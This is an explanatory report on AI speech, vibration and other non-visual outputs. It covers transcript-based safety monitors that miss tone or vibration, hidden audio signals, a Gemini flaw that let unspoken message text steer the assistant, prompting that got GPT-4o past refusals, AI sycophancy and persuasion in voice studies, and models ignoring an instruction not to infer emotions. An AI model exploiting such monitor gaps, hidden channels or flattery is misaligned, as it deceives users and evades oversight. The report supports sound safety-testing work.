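# Sound, touch and other non-visual AI outputs: influence on people, hidden signals and safety testing

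## What AI systems put out besides text and images, and who receives it

Besides showing text and images on a screen, many AI systems now speak, play music, sound alerts and set off vibration motors, and a few laboratory prototypes release warmth or smells. Each means of output, such as a loudspeaker, motor or display, is called an output channel. The main concerns about non-visual channels are that sound or touch might influence people in ways the words alone would not, and that a sound might carry information nobody in the room notices. AI safety testing developed around text and images, and it is less clear how far it now covers the other channels.

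A voice assistant's spoken answer can reach people and machines other than the person who asked for it. Suppose a woman at home asks her smart speaker whether she can take two of her tablets together, and the assistant answers aloud. Her brother, who is in the same room, hears the answer too. A second smart speaker, made by another company, can also pick it up because its microphone is on while it waits for its wake word. In a data centre, a monitoring program may be checking the assistant's speech while it is still talking. The assistant also produces output she can feel, such as when it makes her phone buzz with a reminder.

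### Speech, music, vibration, heat and smell

Speech is the most familiar of these outputs. *The Infinite Dial 2026* (Edison Research, 2026) estimates from a January survey of 2,050 people that 39% of Americans aged 12 and over, about 112 million people, own a smart speaker, up from 34% to 36% in the previous four years. *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (Pew Research Center, 2026) puts the share at 35% of adults, based on a February survey. Amazon (2026) says the new version of its Alexa assistant has hundreds of millions of customers.

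More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). The number who hear it talk must be lower, because that figure includes users of Dictation, which turns speech into text and gives no spoken reply. The full figure is only about 15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, who number about a billion according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). OpenAI expects the share to grow. Atty Eleti, the product lead for ChatGPT Voice, thinks voice could become a kind of primary interface to computing, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026).

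Listeners hear a voice's delivery (its pitch, pace, loudness, emotion and timbre) as well as its words. This is true whether the system reads a finished text aloud (a cascade) or a single model takes in and produces the sound directly (an end-to-end speech model). GPT-Live, the voice model that OpenAI released in July 2026, also listens while it talks, and says "mhmm" or "yeah" to signal attention. These sounds are outputs too, even though they aren't answers, and they may well affect how the conversation feels.

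Other models generate music and sound effects from a written description, and the same technique now produces vibration, a form of haptic output (computer-controlled stimulation of the sense of touch). In *HapticLDM*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the design of Stable Audio, a sound-generating model, to turn a description such as an engine starting into ten seconds of vibration for a virtual-reality controller. They found that vibration conveyed actions and strong emotions such as shock more reliably than calm moods or abstract ideas. They also removed speech recordings from their training data because speech hardly survives conversion into vibration. A phone's vibration can therefore hurry or alarm someone, but it could not easily convey an argument.

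Heat and smell are still uncommon outputs. *Calmables* (2026) describes ear-worn devices that warm the wearer in response to a heart-rate reading, and presents the warmth as a private cue that needs neither screen nor sound. *Design and Integration of Thermal and Vibrotactile Feedback for Lifelike Touch* (2025) describes a heating pad, with a top setting of 40 to 43°C, around the torso of PARO, a robot shaped like a baby seal. The heat doesn't depend on a language model in either device. In *AromaGen*, however, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose mixtures of 12 base odorants from a written or spoken description, and a dispenser worn around the neck released them. Across 50 target smells, their 60 participants matched the mixture to the right target more often than chance would predict. The test was fairly easy because the two wrong options were unrelated smells, such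 as blue cheese and garlic when the target was an orange.

### People for whom sound or touch is the whole interface

For sighted users, sound and vibration mostly accompany a screen. Blind users may have no other output, and those who are also deaf may have only touch. According to Sense International's *Data on deafblindness*, 0.2% of the world's population lives with severe deafblindness and a further 2% with milder forms. In almost all the countries compared by the World Federation of the Deafblind, deafblindness affects less than 0.1% of people aged 40 and under, and the share rises to 6% among those aged 75 and over.

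Such users can read full sentences by touch on a braille display, which has small pins that rise and fall under the fingertips. *BrailleBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 5,570 questions in both print and braille. It found that the models did worse in braille, a persistent gap that widened when both the question and the answer had to be in braille. For output alone, the gap may matter less than it seems, because ordinary software can convert a model's print answer into braille by fixed rules. Zhang and colleagues used such a program to build their own test questions.

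In *AIDEN*, Marquez-Carpintero, Gomez-Donoso and colleagues (2025) built a phone assistant that uses continuous vibration to guide a blind user to an object, and speech mainly to read text aloud and answer questions. The 28 visually impaired people who tried it were largely satisfied. None of the four commercial assistants the researchers compared it with offered guidance by vibration.

Users who depend on one channel often have no second one to check it against. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks while they photographed things and asked an AI application about them. The application answered 22.2% of their questions incorrectly, yet participants rated its trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5. Some errors were hard for users to catch, such as a dose of 200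 mg where the label gave 100 mg. The error rate is probably out of date, because the application ran on GPT-4o and newer models are better. But these users still depend on one channel, so a misleading sound or vibration could harm them more than someone who can glance at a screen.

### Who receives an output, and whether anyone notices

An AI system's spoken answer in a living room can reach four kinds of receiver: the user, a bystander, another device and a safety monitor. They differ in what they can pick up and in what can go wrong. A bystander, such as the user's brother on the sofa, did not ask for the answer and has not agreed to anything. Another device, such as a second smart speaker, can't be persuaded as a person can, but it may respond to the sound with physical effects. Amazon's newest Echo Dot, for example, contains a hub that connects it to lights, locks and thermostats.

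The monitor matters because it may be able to intervene. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, describes checks on both the user's speech and the model's output during the conversation. If the system detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken warning or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. But a monitor can check only what its designers feed into it, so one that receives only speech would miss a phone buzzing on the table.

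Whether a person notices an output is a separate question from who receives it. Influence is an effect on what people believe, feel or choose. Covert signalling means passing information through an output without observers noticing that anything is being sent. People often conflate the two as hidden manipulation, but either can occur without the other.

People can notice a vibration and still be influenced by it. In *Dark Haptics*, Tang, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues (2025) made a phone vibrate strongly when people taking a survey declined an intrusive request. The participants noticed the vibration, and many took it as a warning that they had made a mistake. A few changed their answer. One of them reported feeling compelled to change it, "even though I wasn't sure why", which suggests that people can notice a stimulus without understanding its effect on them. A test that measured only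 whether people felt the vibration would have missed this effect.

Since 31 July 2026, supported audio from GPT-Live, the voice of ChatGPT, has carried a watermark. Listeners do not notice it, but software can use it to detect where a recording came from. OpenAI announced the watermark and offers a public tool for detecting it. There is no reason to think the watermark changes anybody's mind.

An inaudible command is a sound instruction that a device obeys and people nearby do not notice. It also does not need to influence anyone, and the people in the room are affected only by its consequences, such as a lock opening. A stimulus too faint or brief to perceive that still shifted a person's choice would be both hidden and influential. Whether such stimuli work is an empirical question, and the existence of watermarks and inaudible commands is not evidence either way.

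The distinction also determines which evidence is relevant. Researchers need human participants, and usually a comparison group, to measure influence. They need good recordings and the right software to find a covert signal, but may not need participants. Failing to find one is therefore little evidence about whether the other is present.

### Hearing range, masking and sampling rate

Three facts about sound set limits on what people can notice and on what a recording can contain.

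The pitch of a sound depends on its frequency, the number of vibrations per second, measured in hertz (Hz). People hear from about 20 Hz to about 20,000 Hz, or 20 kHz, though the range varies between individuals and sensitivity to the highest frequencies fades with age. Sound above this range is called ultrasound. Below it, people tend to feel strong vibrations more than hear them. Haptic and audible output overlap. Xiong and colleagues focused mainly on vibrations between 40 and 400 Hz, which are within the hearing range. This overlap is why people across a room can hear a phone vibrating on a table.

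A sound within hearing range can still go unheard when another sound covers it, an effect called masking. If a listener in a quiet room can just hear a cat scratching a post at 10 decibels, the scratching may have to reach 26 decibels to be heard over a vacuum cleaner. The 16-decibel difference is the amount of masking. The effect is strongest when the two sounds are close in frequency. Audio compression uses masking to discard parts of a recording that listeners would not hear anyway. Masking is also a hazard for blind pedestrians, since a talking assistant can drown out surrounding sounds that matter for safety. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues moved guidance from speech to vibration partly for this reason.

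Sampling rate limits what digital audio can hold. A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant, and the sampling rate is how many of these numbers there are per second. To capture a vibration, the recording needs more than two samples per cycle, roughly one for the crest and one for the trough. With fewer, the up-and-down movement slips between the samples. So a recording holds only frequencies below half its sampling rate:

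highest frequency < sampling rate ÷ 2

Music CDs are sampled at 44.1 kHz, which captures frequencies up to 22.05 kHz and so covers the full range of human hearing. Voice assistants often use lower sampling rates. Gemini Live, Google's service for spoken conversation, receives audio at 16 kHz and outputs it at 24 kHz, according to Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams*. The model therefore receives nothing above 8 kHz from the user's voice, and its output can contain nothing above 12 kHz.

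An audio stream sampled at 24 kHz cannot hold ultrasound, so testers do not need to search the stream for it. Ultrasound could still be present in the room, because a loudspeaker may distort the signal and other software on the same device may play sound at a higher sample rate. The stream could also carry covert signals at audible frequencies, where other sounds can mask them from listeners.

### The claim that testers have neglected these outputs

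Developers look for safety problems mainly through red-teaming and evaluation suites. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the faults they find. An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests, with scoring rules, that developers or outside researchers can run on different models.

Tang and colleagues write that research on dark patterns, interface designs that push people into choices they did not mean to make, has dealt mainly with visual design and left audio and touch "largely unexplored". Similar claims are common, but this one concerns phone and web design and may not hold for AI safety testing. It needs checking there for each channel, since the answer may differ between them.

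The claim looks plausible for vibration. *HapticLLaMA* (2025), which introduced a model that describes vibrations in words, found little earlier work on whether language models can interpret vibration. A language model would need that ability to monitor haptic output.

The claim is harder to sustain in its simple form for speech, because OpenAI gave voice a good deal of attention before releasing GPT-Live. It built new evaluations around spoken prompts, including real recordings from users who had agreed to share them. Its red-teamers worked on impersonation, emotional reliance, scams, manipulation and various kinds of altered audio. This list of topics doesn't show what the testers examined under each one. A test for manipulation in a voice model, for example, might score the sound of the reply or only the words.

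## How spoken output is made and checked, and what a transcript leaves out

Some voice systems finish the whole answer as text before speaking any of it. Others produce the words and the sound together. The design therefore determines whether a safety check can run before the speech, and whether that check can detect anything about how the speech will sound.

### Cascades

When a woman asks her smart speaker whether she can take two of her tablets together, a speech recognizer in a cascade turns her question into text. A language model then writes an answer to that text, and a speech synthesizer reads the answer aloud.

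Developers can put one filter after the speech recognizer to check the user's request, and another before the synthesizer to check the complete answer while it is still text. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends this design to anyone who wants to inspect or replace each stage, for example to generate speech only after the answer has been approved.

Both filters work on text, so neither checks the recognizer or the synthesizer. If the recognizer mistakes one drug's name for another, the filter and the language model both work from the wrong name, and the answer may be correct but about a drug she doesn't take. The synthesizer sets the pronunciation, pace and pitch after the last check, and it could read "15 milligrams" so unclearly that she hears "50". A developer can catch some of these errors by transcribing the synthesized speech and comparing it with the intended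 text. The comparison still ignores tone, which matters mainly when the synthesizer can sound reassuring or alarmed rather than reading everything in the same neutral voice.

### End-to-end speech models

An end-to-end speech model does the work of all three programs. In GPT-4o, an early example, a single neural network processed every input and output, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). GPT-4o answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as people answer each other.

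The drawback for safety is that there is no finished text to check before the speech is played. A developer who wants to use a text filter has to obtain a transcript as the speech is produced. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, the documentation for one of its programming toolkits, describes a filter that by default checks the transcript every 100 characters and again at the end of the reply. It does not check the sound. A hundred characters is around 17 words, or about seven seconds of speech at an ordinary pace. The transcript is usually ahead of the audio being played, so the filter can often stop an unsafe reply before the user hears it.

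When a user talks over a reply, the toolkit keeps no final transcript of it, and by default it doesn't store the audio in its local history. Someone who later investigates a complaint may find no record of the words or audio the user heard, unless the developer arranged to save them.

A separate recognition model transcribes the user's speech, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the transcript as a rough guide because the voice model may have interpreted the same speech differently. A filter that checks the transcript might therefore approve a request that the voice model took to mean something else. The transcript can also arrive after the reply has begun.

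Developers can also check the generated sound directly, but someone has to build and test a classifier for each thing the check looks for, such as music or an unfamiliar voice. Much of the appeal of text filters is probably that they already exist.

### Systems that listen while they speak

Many voice systems wait for the user to stop talking before they answer. A full-duplex system, such as GPT-Live, listens and speaks at the same time, so it can stop when the user breaks in or keep quiet through a pause. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways to build such a system. Developers can add separate modules, such as a speech detector, to an ordinary model, or they can train the model itself to choose when to speak. Separate modules let a developer log each decision to start or stop, whereas a single model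 generates the timing as part of its output.

*From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) lists what an evaluation has to measure besides the quality of the answers, including whether the system responds at the right moment, stops when it should and ignores speech that isn't meant for it. Suppose the woman says "wait, I meant the other bottle" halfway through the answer. A plain transcript would contain both speakers' words, but it might not show that the assistant talked over her for five seconds.

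Testers commonly play recordings to full-duplex models, but a recording can't react to the model's replies. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) proposes having two such models talk to each other in assigned roles, with a separate judge scoring both afterwards. Each model's behaviour kept changing its partner's during these conversations. A test with fixed recordings would miss an assistant that gradually makes an anxious caller more agitated.

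GPT-Live brings back some of the structure of a cascade. The live model handles the conversation and passes harder work to a second model, while the user can keep talking. Developers can check what the second model returns, as in a cascade. But the live model still produces the speech, so OpenAI advises developers to verify that spoken confirmations match what the system did. For a booking assistant, a developer would listen to the confirmation and then check that the right appointment was saved. OpenAI also recommends having people listen to the speech, alongside automated scoring, to judge pronunciation, naturalness and pace.

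### The case for giving a model less sound

An end-to-end model receives much more than the words of a request, and *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is often more than it needs. The paper starts from the principle of least privilege, a rule in computer security that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires. A PDF reader, for example, doesn't need access to the microphone. The paper suggests that a cascade may be enough for an assistant that only has to carry out spoken commands, and it would keep the user's accent, age and mood from the language model.

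Their experiments tested whether GPT-4o could use this extra information to identify speakers. They gave it recordings of 12 public figures, leaving out clips in which the words alone revealed the speaker. When GPT-4o attempted an answer, it named Donald Trump correctly every time, Barack Obama 64% of the time and the poet Ocean Vuong 11.5% of the time. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse such requests, but simple prompting got around the refusals.

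Another test played models 43 synthetic voices, each speaking the sentence "I consider myself a great construction worker", and asked whether the speaker deserved promotion. GPT-4o recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female ones (34.8%). With so few voices, the size of the gap is very uncertain. The pattern was weaker in the Gemini and Qwen models tested, and some other scenarios showed little or no bias. The finding that the voice changed the decision when the words were identical is more secure. In a cascade, the language model would have received the same text every time.

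The emotion test is the most relevant to how well instructions restrain a model. He and colleagues used a law office as the setting and told the models not to infer emotions there, in line with an EU ban on emotion recognition at work. GPT-4o and Gemini always refused when they were given only transcripts. When they were given the sound, GPT-4o refused for 43.1% of 174 clips and Gemini for none. All these models are now old, and newer ones may follow the instruction better. Even so, giving a model only the transcript avoids having to trust it to ignore the sound.

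Discarding the sound has drawbacks, which He and colleagues partly acknowledge. A pronunciation tutor needs the sound, and for such uses they propose removing only the features the task doesn't require. How to do that is still an open research problem. Some cues also protect the user. If the woman with the tablets is slurring her words, a cascade would probably discard the best sign that she needs help.

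He and colleagues discuss audio input to a model, but the reasoning also applies to audio output. A telephone line that reads out a pharmacy's opening hours doesn't need a voice that can plead or whisper. Restricting it to one neutral voice would reduce what a transcript-based check could miss.

### How much a transcript discards

A rough calculation shows how much of the signal goes missing. Gemini Live produces 24,000 samples of sound a second, and 16 bits per sample is a common format, in which case the stream carries

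24,000 × 16 = 384,000 bits per second.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The words carry far less. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speech conveys about 39 bits of linguistic information a second, as described in CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), a summary by the French national research centre. They recorded ten native speakers in each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts. They then multiplied the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable, which is higher the harder the syllable is to predict from the one before. At 6 bits per syllable and 6.5 syllables per second, for instance, the result is 39. Speakers of Spanish produce many syllables that each carry little, speakers of Vietnamese fewer that carry more, and the products come out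 similar. The ratio of sound to words is then

384,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 9,800, or nearly 10,000 to 1.

The figure of 39 bits a second reflects only one way of counting. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (Kamper, 2026) gives about 28 bits a second for English audiobooks. Kamper used a small language model that predicts each word from a long stretch of preceding text, and better prediction leaves less new information in each word. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the definitions and recordings differ. Using Kamper's figure would put the ratio at almost 14,000 to 1, which doesn't change the conclusion much.

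Both ratios greatly overstate how much room there is to influence a listener. Neighbouring samples of a sound wave resemble each other, so most of the 384,000 bits can be predicted from the rest. Other bits record faint noise, and some carry the speaker's identity, which a listener learns only once because it stays the same from one second to the next.

Speech compression gives a better idea of what listeners need. *Ultra-Low-Bitrate Mel-Spectrogram-based Neural Speech Coding with Flow-Matching-based Refinement and Vocoding-driven Reconstruction* (2026) describes a program that compresses speech to 250 bits a second and rebuilds it. Listeners' average scores for both naturalness and similarity to the original speaker were above 3.5, on what is normally a five-point scale. The compressed rate is about six times Coupé's figure for the words, rather than 10,000 times. In *UMelCodec*, Du, Ai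 and Ling (2026) work at a similar rate, 325 bits a second, and say that preserving fine acoustic detail with so few bits remains a challenge.

These programs succeed partly because they have learned what voices sound like and can fill in plausible detail. The 250 bits are therefore closer to what a listener needs to accept that the same person is saying the same thing than to everything the original recording contained. The limit is different for someone trying to hide data in the sound, because detail that listeners ignore can still carry a signal if it survives compression and room noise.

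A count of bits also leaves out what the missing information is about. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, measured this for sarcasm, emotion and whether a sentence is a question. They trained some classifiers on text and others on sound, and compared how far each reduced the uncertainty about the right label:

information gained = uncertainty before − uncertainty after

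Sound provided more than ten times as much information about sarcasm and emotion as text did, and 2.4 times as much about whether a sentence was a question. Word order often marks a question in English, but "You're leaving already" can be a question through intonation alone.

The sound added a small amount of information in absolute terms, 0.20 bits per sentence about sarcasm and 0.46 about emotion beyond what the text gave. But even 0.20 bits can distinguish a sincere "I really love this place" from a sarcastic one. A filter that checks only the transcript could therefore have almost all of the linguistic content and still get the meaning wrong.

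The ten-to-one ratio probably overstates the advantage of sound over text. Yadavalli and colleagues gave the classifiers one sentence at a time, and they expect earlier sentences would help a reader considerably. Their text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, a weak model by current standards. The researchers also removed the punctuation, whereas many transcription programs add question marks. A capable model reading the full transcript of a conversation would likely pick up some of the information these classifiers missed, especially about emotion.

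### What testing has missed in practice

OpenAI's 2024 evaluations of GPT-4o show that a voice model can be tested extensively with little attention to how it sounds. OpenAI reused many existing written tests by converting them into speech and playing them to the model. It scored only the text of the answers, except where it had to judge the audio itself, as in tests for voice cloning. It found that refusals carried over well from text to speech, with the model avoiding unsafe answers in 95% of the text tests and 93% of the audio ones. OpenAI acknowledged that scoring text could miss background noises, sound effects and replies in the wrong voice.

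In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unintentionally began to imitate the voice of the person it was talking to. The words of such a reply could be harmless, so a transcript might show nothing odd. OpenAI restricted the model to a set of approved voices. It also added a classifier that compared the generated sound with the chosen voice during the reply and blocked the output if they differed. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms were false in English, and 5% in other languages. For GPT-Live, OpenAI's red-teamers found the model's handling of voice cloning acceptable even before safeguards were added.

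A classifier of this kind checks only whose voice is speaking, so an approved voice that suddenly turned cold or frantic could still pass.

Conversely, an assistant can process text that it never speaks. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, the security firm SafeBreach disclosed in June 2026 that Google's Gemini assistant had processed link text in messages without reading it aloud, so people relying on the spoken version didn't hear everything the assistant was acting on. Google had patched the flaw before the disclosure.

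Other failures show up in the words of a spoken answer, but finding them requires testing the voice product. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model looks after distressed people as well when they speak as when they type. They wrote an account of about 120 words in which the narrator, crying and swearing, describes being hurt when a quarrel over a borrowed belonging turned physical. The sample answers mention a fall down the stairs and a bump on the forehead.

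Lee and colleagues gave this account to Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok through each model's ordinary text interface, its voice interface, and the programming interface (API) that developers use to build products. Ten people recorded the spoken version. Claude's API doesn't accept sound, so it received a transcript with measurements of the voice. The researchers collected 30 responses from each model in each condition, 360 altogether, and noted, among other things, whether each response told the user to get medical care. British clinical guidance supports such advice after a head injury if anyone is concerned, however minor the injury seems.

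Every response through the text interface and the API contained the advice. Fewer of the spoken ones did:

| Model | Advised medical care, text | Advised medical care, voice | Median words, text | Median words, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 217 | 76 |
| Gemini | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 404 | 44 |
| GPT | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 118 | 113 |
| Grok | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 388 | 42 |

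Length seems to explain at most part of why spoken answers left out the advice. For every model, the spoken answers that included it were longer than those that didn't. But GPT's spoken answers were about as long as its written ones and still left out the advice in 9 cases. Gemini's spoken answers were as short as its API answers, all 30 of which included it.

GPT's spoken answers were better in at least one respect. Fifteen included a question about the user's safety or injuries, compared with four of its written answers. No API response from any model included such a question, so companies that build assistants on these models may be misled if they rely on tests of the consumer app.

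The study is small and can't isolate the effect of speech. It used a single story in one language, and one model's fall from 30 to 25 might be chance, though all four models moved in the same direction and Grok's fall is far too large to be chance. The interfaces also used different model versions, and GPT's interface answers came from a task-oriented version of ChatGPT instead of the usual chat. Lee and colleagues therefore measured a difference between products, which is still useful for safety testing because products are what people in distress use. The result also limits how far one can rely on OpenAI's 2024 finding that refusals carry over to speech, because refusing a dangerous request is a different behaviour from giving unrequested advice.

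### Stepping in during the conversation

Safeguards on live speech have less time to work than filters on text. A chat service can hold back a paragraph while a filter checks it, but a pause of several seconds would spoil a spoken conversation, and the service can't take back a sentence once the user has heard it.

According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-Live can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken warning, show support resources as text or end the call. Separate automated monitors check for conversations about biological and chemical weapons and can also end the call. If abuse is repeated, they can degrade the service, and OpenAI can act against the account. When GPT-Live hands work to another model, that model's safeguards apply to the result.

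These measures suit some users better than others. A spoken message reaches a driver or a blind person, who might never see a list of helplines on the screen. Ending the call stops a harmful exchange, but it could also cut off someone in crisis. False alarms add to this risk, and OpenAI admitted that its checks on GPT-4o ended some non-English conversations unnecessarily.

OpenAI designed the protections to be on par with those for its text models. The card includes no figures for how often the live checks miss something, how often they step in wrongly or how much a user has typically heard before they step in. Red-teamers tested the model with these protections switched off, so their results show how the model behaves alone but not how well the protections catch its mistakes. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether the live checks receive the sound or a transcript. If they receive only a transcript,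 they could stop the assistant from giving the woman a dangerous dose, but they couldn't detect a voice that frightens her out of taking the correct one.

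## Whether spoken conversation with AI changes opinions

Three experiments have found that speaking with an AI model can change people's opinions on political, social or similar questions, at least in the minutes afterwards. None of them compared the same conversations in voice and text, so they don't show that voice persuades more. Most evidence on AI persuasion comes from typed conversations, and it gives some reason to expect voice to persuade slightly less.

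### Experiments with spoken AI

In 2024 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's voice could shift the party preferences of more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Some listened to a political audio clip made by either GPT-4o or a person, and others talked with either GPT-4o or a person. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones. When OpenAI surveyed people again a week later, it put the effect at 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips, so little or nothing was left.

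Each of these percentages compares GPT-4o with a person doing the same thing, so they don't show that clips changed people's opinions more than conversations did. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as low for GPT-4o's voice and marginally medium for its text, but it used different tests for the two, so the ratings don't establish which is more persuasive. The text test measured opinions on particular political topics and used articles by professional writers as the human benchmark.

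Two years later, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues ran a more detailed experiment, reported in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026). They asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Three groups then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes and answered the question again. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views, so that they also spent time thinking about the topic.

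The three groups differed only in the model's instructions. In two of them, the researchers told GPT-4o which side it supported and asked it to maintain that stance "if tenable". In the third they gave it no stance. They never told it to persuade anyone, but opinions moved in all three groups:

| Stance given to the model | Shift in opinion compared with control | Conversations in which the model offered new evidence | Conversations coded as sycophantic |
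|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 98% | 87% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 88% | 87% |
| None | −0.37 | 73% | 98% |

A negative number is a move towards "not far enough". Since the model with no stance also moved people that way, Frantzi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o already leaned towards that side and so argued better for it. When users disagreed, the "not far enough" model addressed their reasons in 83% of conversations, while the "too far" model did so in 25% and more often changed the subject. But the researchers acknowledge that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far", in which case a model with no leaning might have struggled too.

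Sycophancy, defined here as supporting the user's opinion and avoiding any real challenge to it, was nearly universal but did not predict how much people's opinions changed. Still, people rated sycophantic conversations 1.7 points more persuasive on a scale from 0 to 10, so their sense of having been persuaded may be a poor guide to whether they were.

The finding on sycophancy and opinion change is weaker than it appears. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, so the comparison group was small. The estimated effect was −0.05 points, with an uncertainty range of roughly −0.5 to +0.4, so the true effect could be as large as that of the whole "too far" conversation. The judge model also coded the conversations from transcripts, so it could not detect a flattering tone of voice.

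The experiment can't show what the sound itself contributed, because no group held the conversation in text and every group heard the same style of voice. The system was a cascade whose speech synthesizer was always instructed to speak in a cheerful, positive tone. That tone may have helped or hindered all three models, but it is unlikely to explain the differences between them. Frantzi and colleagues also measured opinions only immediately afterwards, on one topic and with a model that OpenAI has since retired. About 29% of the people who passed the first attention check are missing from the results, apparently in large part because of technical problems.

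The third experiment is much smaller. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), 24 people spoke briefly with GPT-5, which argued against their view on statements such as "Social media are making people stupid." Their beliefs moved further towards the side GPT-5 argued than those of a control group that discussed something unrelated (p = 0.002, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap). The beliefs of two groups of 32 and 106 people who typed instead of speaking also moved more than the control group's.

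The comparison covered 171 people, which leaves only nine for the control group. People in the audio group could also read the transcript on the screen as they talked. The result is some evidence that GPT-5 can persuade people in spoken conversation, but the audio group is too small to show whether it is more or less persuasive in speech than in text.

### Information and the speed of speech

Large experiments with text suggest that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. Speech is a slow way to do that, so a voice may not persuade more than text. OpenAI's red-teamers, however, worried that false information might be more convincing when GPT-4o spoke it, especially if someone told the model to sound emotional.

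Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied typed conversations between 76,977 people and 19 language models. They randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies that rely more on values and rapport were less persuasive than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further opinion shift of about 0.3 points on a 100-point scale.

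That is only a correlation, but a later experiment changed the amount of information directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters, including world champions. The debaters took about a minute and a half to type a reply of about 54 words. The AI models wrote 294 words almost instantly, and they were more persuasive even after the debaters had spent eight hours training with a coaching tool.

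The researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed, with replies of about 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, and the average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, which suggests that false claims also helped persuade people.

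Besides reducing the amount of information, the limits on length and speed made people enjoy the conversations less and feel less understood. These ratings fell only about half as much as ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned. The amount of information is therefore the most likely explanation for the AI's lead, but it may not be the full explanation.

A spoken conversation would fall between the two versions of the AI. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say, and the roughly 1,900 words the unrestricted AI wrote per conversation would take nearly 13. The typed conversations lasted about 14 minutes. If a spoken one lasted as long and the AI talked for half of it, the AI would say about 1,050 words. If the number of claims fell in proportion, it would make about 20 instead of 37.

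Persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim added less than the one before. The restricted AI lost 4.2 points when its claims fell from 37 to 12. The expected loss from falling to 20 is then

4.2 × log(37 ÷ 20) ÷ log(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.3 points.

The AI's full effect was about 14 points, so the slowness of speech would remove roughly a sixth of it. This rough estimate assumes that a claim has the same effect whether people hear it or read it. The loss could be smaller, because the restricted AI made more claims per hundred words than the unrestricted one. It could also be larger in ordinary products, where Lee and colleagues found that spoken answers tend to be short.

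### Trust, attention and the missing comparison

Other features of speech might make up for the lost information. Someone reading a long message can skim it or stop to think of an objection, while a listener has to follow at the speaker's pace. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left readers less opportunity to argue back. Continuous speech could have a similar effect, because although listeners can interrupt, some may be reluctant to.

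A human-like voice may also increase trust. OpenAI raised this possibility for GPT-4o, mainly because it worried that people would believe the model's mistakes. The closest evidence, from research on human persuaders, suggests that the persuasive benefit is small. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a well-powered study in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In another study, skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. A small gain from trust and a small loss from speed might roughly cancel out.

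The argument about information also applies more to opinions than to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that information changed people's attitudes but not their behaviour. In one of its studies, information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to act, for example by signing a petition. A voice assistant that conveyed less information might therefore change fewer opinions but still get just as many people to sign a petition. The three spoken experiments can't test this, because they measured opinions and stated preferences, not actions.

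The best test would randomly assign people to voice or text, keep the model and its instructions the same, and compare the change in opinion. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial with part of this design. For four weeks, people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, either in text or with ChatGPT speaking in a neutral or expressive voice. But the trial measured whether people would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. It did not test whether ChatGPT could change their views on a topic.

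Frantzi and colleagues call the evidence comparing voice and text agents sparse. They cite one comparison, by Hilde Voorveld and colleagues in 2025, which looked at attitudes towards a brand. No trial appears to have compared the two for political opinions. Experiments that vary the voice but keep the words the same can show the effect of the sound, but not whether reading the same words would have persuaded people more.

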